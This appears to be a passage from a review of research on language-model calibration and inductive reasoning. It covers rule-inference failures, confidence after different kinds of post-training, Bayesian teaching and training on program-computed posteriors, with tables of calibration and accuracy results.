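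Reviewers then read the failed reasoning of three of the models. They attributed fewer than 8% of failures in each game to stopping too early or too late, so the length of the reasoning does not seem to have been the main problem. The most common fault, accounting for 40% to 61% of failures, was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. Another 10% to 29% came from generalising from a few examples without checking the rule, which is the fault closest to overstating the evidence.

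The comparison has weaknesses. The DeepSeek reasoning model had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion, so the two differed in more than reasoning. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also the judge. It judged whether each stated rule matched the hidden one, so a model could lose credit for a different rule that fitted everything it had seen. In one poker game, for example, a hand of five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. OpenAI's o3 concluded that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. That rule explains the result equally well, though other hands in the record may have contradicted it.

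Reasoning became more useful when the researchers structured it. They prompted the model to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against further cases. They also included worked examples without arithmetic and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. Together, the changes raised accuracy on several of the invented chess and dice rules by 20% to 40%, and the reasoning models then beat the non-reasoning models in most games.

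Reasoning helped without such guidance in other tasks, such as simple ProteinWorld. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 also did well on most of HypoSpace, where they had to propose the hypotheses themselves. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning harms induction in general, and better evidence that a model needs to check its first rule. Finding better rules also doesn't ensure that a model will express uncertainty, since the two open reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* abstained less often than the models they were built from.

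### Confidence before and after reasoning

If reasoning can entrench a mistake, confidence late in the reasoning may be misleading. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared confidence at different points in the reasoning after three kinds of training. They started each time from the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the same set of maths problems:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions by a stronger model.
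- In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward whenever its final answer was right.
- In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions, and the stronger model's token probabilities served as the target at each step.

The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the token probabilities favoured one continuation. The first column below shows how well the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The other columns show the accuracy of the most common answer when the model attempted each problem many times, first counting all attempts and then only the most confident tenth.

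| Training | Confidence before reasoning | All solutions vote | Most confident tenth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence tended to be higher on the problems it would fail, but its confidence over a whole solution was useful for picking out better answers. After distillation, by contrast, the model's early confidence was informative, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. A single calibration score would not show either pattern.

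These results come from one small model tested only on mathematics, and two of the four tests contain just 30 problems each. They show that the kind of training affects when a model's confidence is informative, but they don't show that the same pattern would appear when a model infers a rule from examples.

Training can also teach a model to revise its confidence after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's confidence both before and after it reasons. On one maths test, a model with 30 billion parameters began with an average confidence of 94% on questions it would get right and 91% on those it would get wrong. After reasoning, its average confidence fell to 87% on the questions it got right and much further, to 65%, on those it got wrong.

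### Learning to imitate an ideal updater

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Listing relevant properties helped several models narrow their rules in the number task, but general warnings often made models abstain too much. Training can instead show a model directly how beliefs should change with evidence.

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that recommends flights and updates its beliefs about a user's preferences by Bayes' rule. They then fine-tuned language models to make the same recommendation as the program in each round.

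In a simplified example of such a program, a user cares about either speed or price, with equal probability, and chooses a flight that suits her preference 80% of the time. Suppose she picks a fast, expensive flight twice and then a cheap, slow one.

| After her | Probability that she cares about speed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| First choice (fast) | 0.80 | Fast flight |
| Second choice (fast) | 0.94 | Fast flight |
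| Third choice (cheap) | 0.80 | Fast flight |

The recommendation stays the same in every row even though the probability changes. A language model that learns only from the last column is trained on an ideal reasoner's choices without its confidence in them, so a perfect imitator would give the fast flight a probability close to 100% in every row. Across many users, the model can still learn to weigh evidence correctly, because the recommendation changes once the evidence is strong enough.

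Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) report in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the skill transferred to other recommendation tasks with a similar structure. The models improved in what they predicted or recommended, but this is not evidence that they would report better confidence figures or explain their doubts in words. Inferring a rule for numbers would also be much further from the training task than those recommendation tasks were.

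### Training on whole posteriors

Zhang and colleagues developed a method that teaches the uncertainty as well as the best answer. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes a scenario with a few observations, usually three or four, and several questions.
2. A language model turns the scenario into a program that defines hidden quantities, such as each player's skill and effort, and how they produce the results.
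3. The program runs and calculates the posterior for each question, given the observations.
4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller language model to assign the same probabilities to the possible answers.

In one scenario, teams of watchmakers compete in three challenges, and Felix is on the losing team each time. One question is where he ranks in skill among 100 watchmakers, with higher numbers meaning more skill. The program's posterior mean is 34. Three losses count against him, but his teammates and the conditions may have been partly to blame.

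The method doesn't use rewards. It penalises the difference between the program's probability for each answer, p, and the model's, q:

loss = −(sum of p × log q over all answers)

The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the program's. Suppose the program gives Felix a 25% chance of ranking 24th, 50% of ranking 34th and 25% of ranking 44th. A model that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 1.04, while one that gives 5%, 90% and 5% has a loss of 1.55. If the target were only the mean, 34, the first model's loss would be 0.69 and the second's 0.11, so training would favour the overconfident model.

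The researchers produced 14,912 scenarios about sport, healthcare and general topics, and used this kind of data to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They tested the models on patterns of results that were absent from training, such as a player who wins every match but one. Training brought the models' estimates substantially closer to the programs'. Training on sport alone also improved estimates about healthcare. Without this training, even Gemini 3.1 Pro gave less accurate estimates than the original Llama model.

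Training also brought Llama's judgements about sport closer to people's. Its answers explained 51% of the variation in people's average answers before training and 78% after, about the same as programs written for those scenarios. In a small test, the researchers edited one scenario step by step so that the results increasingly favoured one player, Jamal. Both versions of Llama raised their estimates of his skill, but the untrained version's estimates levelled off sooner.

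These scenarios are close to the few-example case, but the correct answers are only as reliable as the programs that produce them. In one of the researchers' examples, Tariq and Leo win comfortably in calm weather and later lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya, when they are tired and the wind is strong. The program gives a probability of 0 that they would comfortably win a rematch in calm weather. That answer is hard to defend after so few matches, and a model trained on it would learn to be overconfident.

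Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared the training with temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, using one setting chosen for each benchmark. The table gives the expected calibration error for Llama 3 8B.

| | Original | Original with scaling | Trained | Trained with scaling |
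|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.080 |

The training improved calibration on all five benchmarks, but scaling alone did better on three of them, so much of the gain resembles a general softening of the model's probabilities. Unlike scaling, training needs no separate setting for each benchmark, and combining the two gave the lowest error on four of the five. Training on full posteriors also worked better than training on means. On MMLU, a version of Llama trained only on the mean answers still had an error of 0.216.

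Accuracy rose much less (on MMLU, for example, from 60.0% to 61.2%). These gains are all in predictive probabilities for numbers or multiple-choice options. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models would state better confidence figures or mention their uncertainty in an ordinary answer.

Transfer was weakest on the flight task from Qiu and colleagues, in which the model chooses one of three flights. Llama's accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Its average loss on the correct flight fell from 2.91 to 1.25, so it was much less confident in its mistakes. But a model that always gave each flight a probability of one third would have had a lower loss, 1.10.
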